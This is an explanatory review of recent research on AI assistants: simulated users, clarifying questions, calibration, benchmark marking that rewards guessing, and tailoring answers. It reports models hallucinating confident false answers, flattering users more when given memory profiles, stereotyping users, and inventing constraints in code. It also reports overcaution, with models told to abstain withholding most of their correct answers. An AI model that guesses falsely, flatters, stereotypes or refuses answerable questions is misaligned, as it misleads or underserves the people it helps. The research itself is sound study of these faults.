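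To see how real operators reply, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. They also ran the tasks with an ordinary simulated user that had the same facts and rules for replying. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at the trouble without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated user left that fact out of only 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

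Because of this difference, the simulated user made it harder for the assistant to produce a feasible first plan but easier to correct an infeasible one. The first plan was infeasible in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% with the simulated user, while the final plan was infeasible in 7.6% and 6.1%.

The researchers then built a second simulated user that behaved more like the people. It leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and it played the operator in the tests that produced the 58% to 98% range. Those figures might well have been lower with people as the operator. With this simulated user, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible on 16 of the 24 smaller tasks, about twice the rate when people played the operator on 22 of those tasks. The comparison is loose because the runs also differed in their optimization software and in how strictly they limited broad questions.

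Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave their information early, rarely seemed unsure and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Using a more capable model to play the user didn't reliably help.

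Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers understated assistants' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Checks on simulated users can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered a simulated user to give one assistant kinder feedback, which changed the assistants' ranking, but none of four sets of checks detected the alteration.

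How the simulated user replies also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), it answers a question with the exact text the researchers removed from the task. Asking "Could you tell me more?" would therefore get all of the missing information, while the same question would get none in Ask2Decide, and a person would probably give some of it.

A test with simulated users is most convincing when it compares two conditions under the same simulator and the gap is large. In Ask2Decide, the gap between having the facts supplied and having them missing persisted with both simulated users. Small differences between models are less reliable, as are estimates of how often an assistant would fail with real people. The same caution applies to the scores that FinInteract and Tao et al. report for models that could ask questions.

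### Questions people can answer

A question about the right thing still doesn't help if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied this with 500 reports of software problems. GPT-5 rewrote each report with some information left out, then GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions to recover it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

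The answerable questions tended to be about things users could see, copy or run, such as "Which Python version?" or "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it crashed). The unanswerable ones were often about the software's inner workings or required expert judgment, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" or "What is the optimal version?", and a typical user who could answer those might not need to file a report.

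Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave the replies to a coding agent and counted how many of 250 problems it solved. The agent solved 22.4% from the shortened reports alone and 41.6% from the full ones. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, and with the replies the agent solved 35.6%. A small model the researchers had trained to ask questions did about as well, at 36.8%, with only 3.0 questions per report. When its training ignored whether the questions could be answered, the agent solved 24.4%, little more than with no questions.

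Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and from the trained model were answerable. That figure is uncertain because GPT-5 judged answerability from the text of the reports. Users may know their Python version without having mentioned it, or may have forgotten something they wrote.

When an assistant asks about matters of taste, the user may not have an answer yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference, request examples or request an explanation. All 25 needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any written reply as a preference, which may overstate the rates, but the result fits ordinary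 experience, since few people can say whether they prefer viscose or lyocell until someone explains the difference.

When a shopper hasn't yet formed a preference about some feature of a sweater, the assistant should show two or three sweaters or explain the choice before asking. In a test with simulated shoppers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start. When the shopper had to form them over five turns of conversation and then pick from the model's list, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. Saracay and colleagues programmed the shoppers to form certain preferences only after seeing an example or an explanation, so the drop may differ for real shoppers, depending on how closely they behave this way.

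### Asking well and stopping in time

Even good questions become a burden if there are too many of them. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score whole conversations to take account of this. Their test, RegretBench, contains 6,664 ambiguous requests, mostly general-knowledge questions with some product searches. A simulated user has one meaning in mind, and the model can ask up to five times before it commits to an answer. Its reward is

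1 if it finds the right meaning (otherwise 0), minus a cost for the text it writes, minus penalties.

The penalties apply to faults such as asking irrelevant questions or continuing to ask after the meaning is clear. "Regret" here means how far the model's reward falls short of a reference strategy's, which differs from its meaning in Ask2Decide.

On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, in 79.3% and 79.5% of conversations. But Llama averaged 2.1 turns to GPT-4.1's 1.2 and incurred more penalties, so its reward was 0.44, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4.1. Accuracy alone would not show this difference. K2Think V2, a reasoning model, is the most extreme case. It was right 74.5% of the time but had a reward of −4.24. It asked a lot, averaging 4.1 turns per conversation, but its penalty per turn was also about twelve times GPT-4.1's,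 so most of the negative score reflects how much it wrote rather than how often it asked.

The simulated user's behavior also affected the results. Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 with a cooperative user to 0.43 with a vague one and 0.40 with one who contradicted themselves. Llama 4 Maverick found the right meaning almost as often with difficult users as with cooperative ones, but needed more turns.

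RegretBench scores a wrong answer as 0, which amounts to setting L to 0 in the rule for asking. With p = 0.6, the largest acceptable penalty for asking a question is then 0.4, half the limit when L is 1. The test therefore favors brevity more than someone with a medical or legal problem would want. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may call for extra confirmation.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, looked at how models go wrong when they should ask. They took 750 programming problems and made each one unclear in three ways, for 2,250 tasks in total. They removed the goal, removed a necessary condition, or replaced a precise term with a vague one, such as "organize" for "sort". Eleven coding agents then dealt with a simulated user that gave scripted replies to relevant questions. Li and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

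- **Silent assumption.** The agent picks a likely meaning and writes the code without mentioning the ambiguity. One agent took "organize" to mean "sort in ascending order".
- **Generic question.** The agent asks something like "Can you provide more details?", which gives the user no idea what is missing.
- **Invented constraint.** The agent makes up a requirement, for example by announcing that it will assume the data is sorted.

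They don't give counts, but write that silent assumption was the most common when the agent had only one turn. The agents also spread out their questions differently. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, each after 1.5 turns on average, often by asking several things at once. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, after an average of 2.4 turns, and tended to ask one question, wait, and only then identify something else it needed to know. Asking several things together means fewer interruptions, although a long list of questions can be as tiresome as a long exchange.

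Every agent had instructions to ask when a task was ambiguous, so the results measure how well the agents ask, not how readily they would ask without being told to. Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of the clear tasks and 9% of the unclear ones. The task design largely explains that gap, since no programmer could reliably guess a deleted goal.

### How people feel about being asked

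The rule for asking depends on k, and developers might fear that questions annoy people. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with 180 participants making everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the rest immediately.

People didn't seem to mind being asked questions. Those who were asked felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9), and only 17% agreed that replying took extra effort. But they got only two questions, each with two options, and the researchers had selected the questions for relevance. The study therefore shows that k can be low, but it provides little evidence about a fifth question or a badly chosen one.

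It also found a less obvious drawback to asking questions. Two of the three answers each participant saw broke a stated requirement, such as a deadline for installing a lock. Participants who had been asked questions spent less time reading the answers (55 seconds, against 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% against 39%). They also accepted more of the correct ones (76% against 61%). They were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the error was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

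The questions may have made people feel that the assistant had dealt with the matter. But the assistant's answers also followed the preferences those people had just given, while the other group was assigned preferences at random, so the study can't separate the two effects. Either way, an assistant that has asked about part of a task should check that part carefully, because the user is less likely to.

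### Alternatives to a question

An assistant can often avoid asking by stating an assumption and going ahead. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants average registration fees from two tables that contain duplicate records. The assistant does the work and adds that it kept the latest record by date because the user hadn't said how to handle duplicates. The user gets a result immediately and knows what to correct. ClarEval would count a similar remark, "I will assume the data is sorted", as an invented constraint. That seems too harsh when the user can read the remark and object, but it is fair if the assumption is unlikely or the user has no way to judge it.

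An assistant can answer for each possible case when there are few cases and the user can find out which one applies. For example, giving a tenant both possible notice dates is usually better than asking which case applies, because the tenant may not have the lease to hand and the answer will still be useful later.

For someone like the manager who asked about the Henderson account, it may be best to write a draft. Suppose a right draft is worth 1, and having to reject a wrong draft before getting a right one reduces that value by c. If the user always notices a wrong draft, drafting is worth 1 − (1 − p)c on average, where p is the chance that the first draft is right. Drafting is better than asking when (1 − p)c is less than k, the value lost by asking a question. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, a draft is worth 0.8, so asking is better only if it reduces the value by less than 0.2.

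However, users don't always notice that a draft is wrong. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants who got no questions said afterwards that they had noticed the specific error in only half of the faulty answers, even though the requirements were on the screen. If users miss half of the wrong drafts and each miss carries a loss of L = 1, the value of drafting falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and asking is better if its burden on the user is below 0.5. Drafting therefore suits a cover letter, where the user can see at once that the tone is wrong, but not a dose or a legal deadline. It is also a poor choice when the assistant acts directly, for instance by booking a flight, because the user may have paid before noticing the mistake.

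## Admitting ignorance, and why exam marking punishes it

Clarifying questions help when the user has the missing fact, but sometimes the assistant itself lacks the knowledge to answer. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked where the user had come across the letters.

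In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, use this example to introduce hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods. They argue that ordinary exam marking helps hallucinations persist because a model that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance.

### Two reasons to say "I don't know"

PGGB does stand for something, so a better-informed assistant could answer. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing, and the assistant must say who likely planted the bomb. The story doesn't contain enough information to tell, and general knowledge wouldn't help. "I don't know" is an honest reply to either question, but with PGGB the assistant is admitting a gap in its own knowledge, while with the bombing it is giving the correct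 answer.

An ordinary answer key can handle the bombing question, because the examiner can store "can't be determined" as the correct answer, as BBQ does. The key for PGGB contains the real meaning, so an admission of ignorance doesn't match it and gets 0. The difference also matters to users, who can stop looking if they learn that a question has no answer, but can look elsewhere if the assistant merely doesn't know it.

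Abstention is a reply that withholds a definite answer by admitting ignorance, stating uncertainty or naming what is missing. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, study it only for questions with a checkable answer. They give the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file for damages. A friend who knows courts only from television should say they don't know, while a friend who has just filed a case in the same court could reasonably answer. Both might have the same deadline in mind, so whether to give an answer depends on the support behind it as well as on whether it is right.

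### Calibration

To withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, an assistant has to be able to identify them. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In the strict version, a fraction t of the answers given with confidence t are correct, for every value of t. By the same standard, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

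Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions and 20% sure of its answers to 50 others. If it is calibrated, it will get 45 of the first group right and 10 of the second. If it claimed to be 90% sure of all 100, it would still get 55 right, but it would be badly overconfident.

Researchers commonly measure this in two ways. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The calibrated model in the example scores 0.125 and the overconfident one 0.37. To compute expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. The error is 0 for the calibrated model and 0.35 for the overconfident one.

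ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions were almost impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103, about level with the one person who took the test (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

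That last comparison doesn't measure calibration alone, because the Brier score also reflects how much a model knows. A model that is right half the time and always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated yet scores 0.25. But a calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show overconfidence.

A model doesn't need broad knowledge to recognise its limits. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will withhold doubtful answers. One that answered every question wrongly and attached a confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignored the percentages would see only false answers. The model also needs a rule for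 when to withhold an answer, and the marking scheme determines which rule scores best.

### Why guessing always pays

Under ordinary marking, a model scores best by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this from three assumptions: the marker gives each reply either 1 or 0, abstentions always get 0, and some reply would get 1. The model's uncertainty about which reply is right can be expressed as a probability for each. Because at least one reply is right, these probabilities add up to at least 1, so if the number of possible replies is finite, at least one must have a probability above zero. That probability is the reply's expected mark, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

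The proof holds however unsure the model is. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over a thousand strangers, a model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, which gives it higher accuracy than a model that always says "I don't know". The proof doesn't cover the bombing question in BBQ, because abstaining is the answer that scores 1 there.

In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the point by comparing two models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would admit to being unsure, and it gets the higher score.

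A penalty for errors changes this. As in the rule for asking, an answer that is right with probability p is worth p − (1 − p)L on average if errors cost L. An abstention is worth 0, so answering is better when

p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 0% under ordinary marking, 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. The table applies these thresholds to the calibrated model described above, which can answer all 100 questions or only the 50 on which its confidence is 90%.

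| | Answers all 100 | Answers the surer 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 45 |
| Wrong | 45 | 5 |
| Score with L = 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Score with L = 0.2 | 46 | 44 |
| Score with L = 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Score with L = 3 | −80 | 30 |

Answering everything wins by ten points on accuracy (the L = 0 row) but loses by thirty when L = 1. Guessing can be sensible even when errors are penalized, as in the L = 0.2 row, because the threshold for guessing there is about 17% and the model is 20% sure.

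An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns 0.75 and an error 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, just as with L = 3. Neither idea is new, and some human exams have long used negative marking to discourage blind guesses.

### False answers before any exam

Exam marking can't be the original cause of hallucinations, because models produce them straight after pretraining, when they have only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues explain this by comparing writing true statements with recognizing them. Any language model can be used as a checker by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. The model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least about twice this checker's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements, provided that there are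 many more ways to be wrong than right and that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated.

A birthday missing from the training text can't be inferred from any pattern, so the checker can do little better than guess at random. Its error rate is close to 50%, and the model's rate of false statements about such birthdays is therefore close to 100%. The same models rarely misspell words because spelling has regular patterns.

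The theory also gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. Capitals of countries appear often in the text, and models seldom get them wrong.

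Even so, hallucinations aren't inevitable in a finished assistant, since later training can teach it to abstain. In this argument, marking is one reason developers haven't fully removed the habit at that stage. Either form of exam tuning could be responsible. Training may reward guesses, though only comparing models before and after training can show this. Developers may also choose between versions by accuracy, which discards the more cautious ones.

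### What the scores reward in practice

OpenAI's o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini are a real pair of models like A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini's accuracy was nearly five points higher, but it made more than three times as many errors. With L = 1, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

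Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. It had mostly been right to abstain in the first test, and its lower accuracy there was due more to caution than to a lack of knowledge.

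The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks from the mid-2025 versions of four leaderboards to see how common this marking is. Nine gave no credit, or virtually none, for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, which has a language model grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it isn't much help, while a fair reply containing some hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

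They also tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors. In this method, the model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise abstains. The researchers ran four models on SimpleQA with and without this check. Some runs used questions with no mention of marking, while others included the marking scheme in the question, which the researchers call an open rubric. Each cell shows the average mark per question without the check, then with it.

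| Model | Accuracy, scheme unstated | L = 1, scheme unstated | Accuracy, scheme stated | L = 1, scheme stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

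The first two columns together give the error rates. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its accuracy also fell by ten points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the scheme was stated, the check improved every score.

The small gains in the third column should be read with care because the check was different. Abstaining made no sense when only right answers counted, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The second column shows that a penalty makes the original check worthwhile even if the model isn't told about it. Stating the scheme also lets the model adjust. Without the check, GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

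The four models didn't adjust enough to the marking scheme, although the question stated it. Without the check, they all scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

The experiment shows which choice earns higher accuracy, but not which one developers have made. OpenAI and Google publish results on several of the reviewed benchmarks when they release models, so they evidently care about these scores. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so a developer can accept a lower score in return for fewer errors.

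### When nobody states the penalty

People who ask an assistant about PGGB don't add that a wrong answer will lose three points. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated scoring scheme are closer to real use. They propose that an exam repeat its questions under several penalties and test whether the model adjusts, much as students guess more freely in an exam than in ordinary life. It remains unclear whether a model that responds to a stated three-point penalty will be equally careful when a dog owner asks about a dose and mentions no penalty, and their experiment doesn't test this.

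The right penalty also varies. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up load limit for an elevator could kill someone, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. If the question states L, examiners don't have to agree on how bad each error is, but the model also doesn't have to judge the stakes, which is a large part of an assistant's job. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an exam could test that judgment by setting a suitable penalty for each question without stating it, though they note that assessing different harms is difficult.

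OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% on real questions, because some have no answer that anyone could find. If that is right, even better models will sometimes need to abstain.

A more practical worry is that models will abstain too much. An assistant that says "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but nobody would use it. Zong and colleagues measured this on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. When a model abstained, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

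With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it got 22% of its answers wrong, but it answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same instruction, the older Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions.

Stating payoffs worked better. The researchers offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, asked for a confidence level, and added some principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 70%. About 65% of the model's answers were right, so it was still somewhat overconfident. With this model, the researchers could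 have done slightly better by having it state its confidence and discarding the least confident answers themselves, but on average across three models the full prompt targeted errors better.

A penalty doesn't have to make an assistant timid. A model that always abstains scores 0 under the L scheme, so one that answers when it has good reason will beat it. The scheme is still cruder than ordinary speech, because it scores only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It has no separate mark for "I would guess", or for "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for an exact date. The injured person may need a reply like that, saying that the deadline is probably a year but that they should check with the court this week.

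### Current models under a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created a prominent test that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the L = 1 scheme on a scale from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above 0.

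Scores have risen a lot since then. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a score of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third with a score of 20. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that Artificial Analysis removed because they had become too easy, and ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67.

The table shows the share of wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, and the score each model would have received if 3 points were deducted for each error. The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

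| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score with L = 1 | Score with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 |

Fable 5.1 got about two more questions in a hundred right than Fable 5 and about two more wrong. That is an improvement in accuracy, a tie at L = 1, and a step back at L = 3. Fable 5.2 improved on both counts, on a harder set of questions. The last column is only a rough guide, since a model told that each error carried a penalty of 3 might have abstained more.

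Even Fable 5.2 doesn't admit ignorance very readily. Of the 21% of questions it failed to get right, it answered more than half wrongly and left the rest blank or incomplete. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they failed to get right. They score below Fable 5.2 overall, which implies that they got no more than about 65% of the questions right. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, though, either Gemini model would overtake Fable 5.2 as long as it got about half of the questions right. So the best model for a pub quiz may not be the best when wrong answers do more harm, as with advice about a sick dog.

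Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all failures, which include abstentions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's rate rose by 14 points to 50%, while its overall score improved by 7 points. The model may be guessing more often instead of abstaining, but the rate can also rise because a model has learned something. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right, gets 200 wrong and abstains on 200. Its rate is 50%. If it learns the answers to the 200 questions it skipped, its rate rises to 100%, although it still makes 200 errors.

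The hallucination rate now affects one of the main rankings. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gave a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. The model in the example would get 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its rate, or 8.5 in total. If it guessed on the 200 questions it used to skip and got half of them right, it would get 7 for accuracy and nothing for its rate, so guessing would lower its ranking. Few leaderboards worked this way when Kalai and colleagues did their review. Such a fix can be awkward, however, because a model that really learned all 200 answers would also drop, from 8.5 points to 8. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions on which "I don't know" still scores nothing.

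## Fitting an answer to the person who asked

An assistant can know an answer, be right to trust it, and still write a reply that doesn't help the reader. For example, the request "Can you explain compound interest?" is complete and unambiguous, and textbooks agree on the answer. But a 12-year-old, someone behind on a credit card, and an actuary might all type it, and each needs a different reply.

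Tailoring means changing the content or form of an answer to suit the needs, knowledge and situation of the person asking. A closed-answer exam gives each reply a mark S(q, a), which depends only on the question q and the reply a. The value of tailored help also depends on the person u, so a marker has to judge S(q, a, u).

A single answer key can therefore fail even when a question has only one reading. If no reply is good enough for both the child and the actuary, any key the examiner stores will be wrong for at least one of them. Sometimes one reply works for everyone, such as one that gives a tenant both possible notice dates. An examiner can also store a separate key for each person, but then has to tell the model who is asking.

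*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safety ratings change when the rater knows about the user. The researchers put general questions about money and health to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a particular user's profile. For people with several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness, the same replies dropped from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few problems, they scored 5 to 6. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because the researchers didn't check o3's ratings against human experts, and a profile full of misfortunes may bias o3 toward finding danger.

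### One question, three replies

The 12-year-old needs one idea and a few numbers. In an account that pays 10% a year, $100 becomes $110 after one year and $121 after two, because in the second year the bank also pays interest on the first year's $10. After ten years there is about $259, compared with $200 if the interest had earned nothing. A good reply could stop there and invite the child to work out year three.

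Someone who has fallen behind on a $2,000 card balance has a more urgent problem. The card charges 24% a year, applied as 2% each month. If they pay nothing, they will owe about $2,536 after a year, before any late fees. The first month's interest is $40, so paying $40 a month would never reduce the debt, while $100 a month would clear it in 26 months. This reply should open with what to do, such as asking the lender to freeze the interest and finding a free debt adviser, and explain afterwards, since a worried reader may not get to the end.

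The actuary doesn't need compound interest explained. They may want to convert between ways of stating a rate. For example, 24% a year, charged monthly, is an effective annual rate of 1.02¹² − 1, or 26.82%, and a continuously compounded rate of 12 ln 1.02, or 23.76%. They may also want a paragraph to send to a client, so the assistant has good reason to ask what they need.

The three replies differ in content, depth, order and next step, but not in the facts. All three apply the same rule, that interest accrues on a balance that includes earlier interest, and the actuary would find no mistake in the other two. The child's reply can leave out logarithms, but it would be wrong to tell the child that savings double every ten years whatever the interest rate, or to leave the $2,536 out of the borrower's reply because it is upsetting.

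A long reply that covers all three readers can still serve some of them badly, because detailed guidance that helps beginners distracts people who already know the subject. *Rethinking pre-training* explains that education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

Writing for a stated audience is harder for a model than it sounds. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level identified it for about half of the explanations, when guessing would give a third. Most of the explanations read like high school material. Raters identified the level for 79% of the explanations that the researchers had picked from the web by hand, which covered 40 of the questions. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the gap may well be smaller now.

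### Flattery, stereotypes and mere recall

Tailoring an answer becomes flattery when the changes are meant to please the person instead of help them. A useful check is to imagine that the person had hoped for the opposite answer, which might reasonably change the tone of the reply but shouldn't change its verdict.

Suppose the borrower writes, "I've stopped opening the letters, but a month or two won't hurt, will it?" Telling them that many people stop opening their letters is kind and true, and it may get them to open theirs. Telling them that waiting won't hurt is flattery. A reply that offers comfort and practical steps but never mentions the growing debt is harder to judge. It still fails the borrower because, although it contains no false statement, it leaves them with a false belief that will cost them money.

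*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models flatter users more when they know about them. The researchers collected two weeks of everyday chats from 38 college students, then had five models give personal advice with and without that background. A model judge checked whether each reply acknowledged any wrongdoing by the user. Giving the models a short summary of the user, called a memory profile, raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The newer GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so part of the effect may come from the presence of a long conversation rather than from information about the user.

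Stereotyping replaces evidence about the individual with assumptions about a group. It is hard to distinguish from fitting an answer to the person when one clue supports some conclusions and not others. If the question about compound interest arrives in halting English, short sentences will probably help, but the writer's English doesn't show how much mathematics they know. They could be an actuary from São Paulo, so the best reply may combine very plain English with the full formula.

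Models can draw unjustified conclusions about the person asking. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested three models on cues associated with 13 demographic groups and found that all three guessed the user's identity from stereotypes, especially for gender and race. For several groups, the models kept doing this even when the user had said at the start that they belonged to a different group. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) added short biographies to the start of multiple-choice questions, varying the person's education, English and country. The correct option doesn't depend on who is asking, so any drop in accuracy is a fault. The three models tested, all now old, gave vulnerable users disproportionately worse answers. To separate inference from stereotyping, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) gives each of its 1,000 invented users some preferences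 that fit their group's stereotype and some that contradict it.

An assistant can also remember everything a person has said and still serve them badly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes Sichuan food. That preference is irrelevant when they check the weather and may be useful when they order dinner. If they are vegetarian, their diet should govern every order. The choice is harder when the vegetarian asks for a restaurant for a colleague's farewell dinner. Their diet still matters because they have to eat too, but the assistant should suggest a place with one good meatless dish rather than a vegetarian restaurant for all twelve people. A recall test would credit either suggestion, because both show that the assistant remembered the diet.

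### Applying a stated preference

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether a model acts on something the user said earlier. For example, a user mentions disliking jazz, chats about unrelated things, then asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of preferences and requests on 20 topics, choosing requests for which a generic reply would probably go against the preference. Each preference appears in three forms, one stated outright and two that the model has to infer. Claude 3 Sonnet graded the replies, and 5% of the 200 verdicts checked by hand were wrong.

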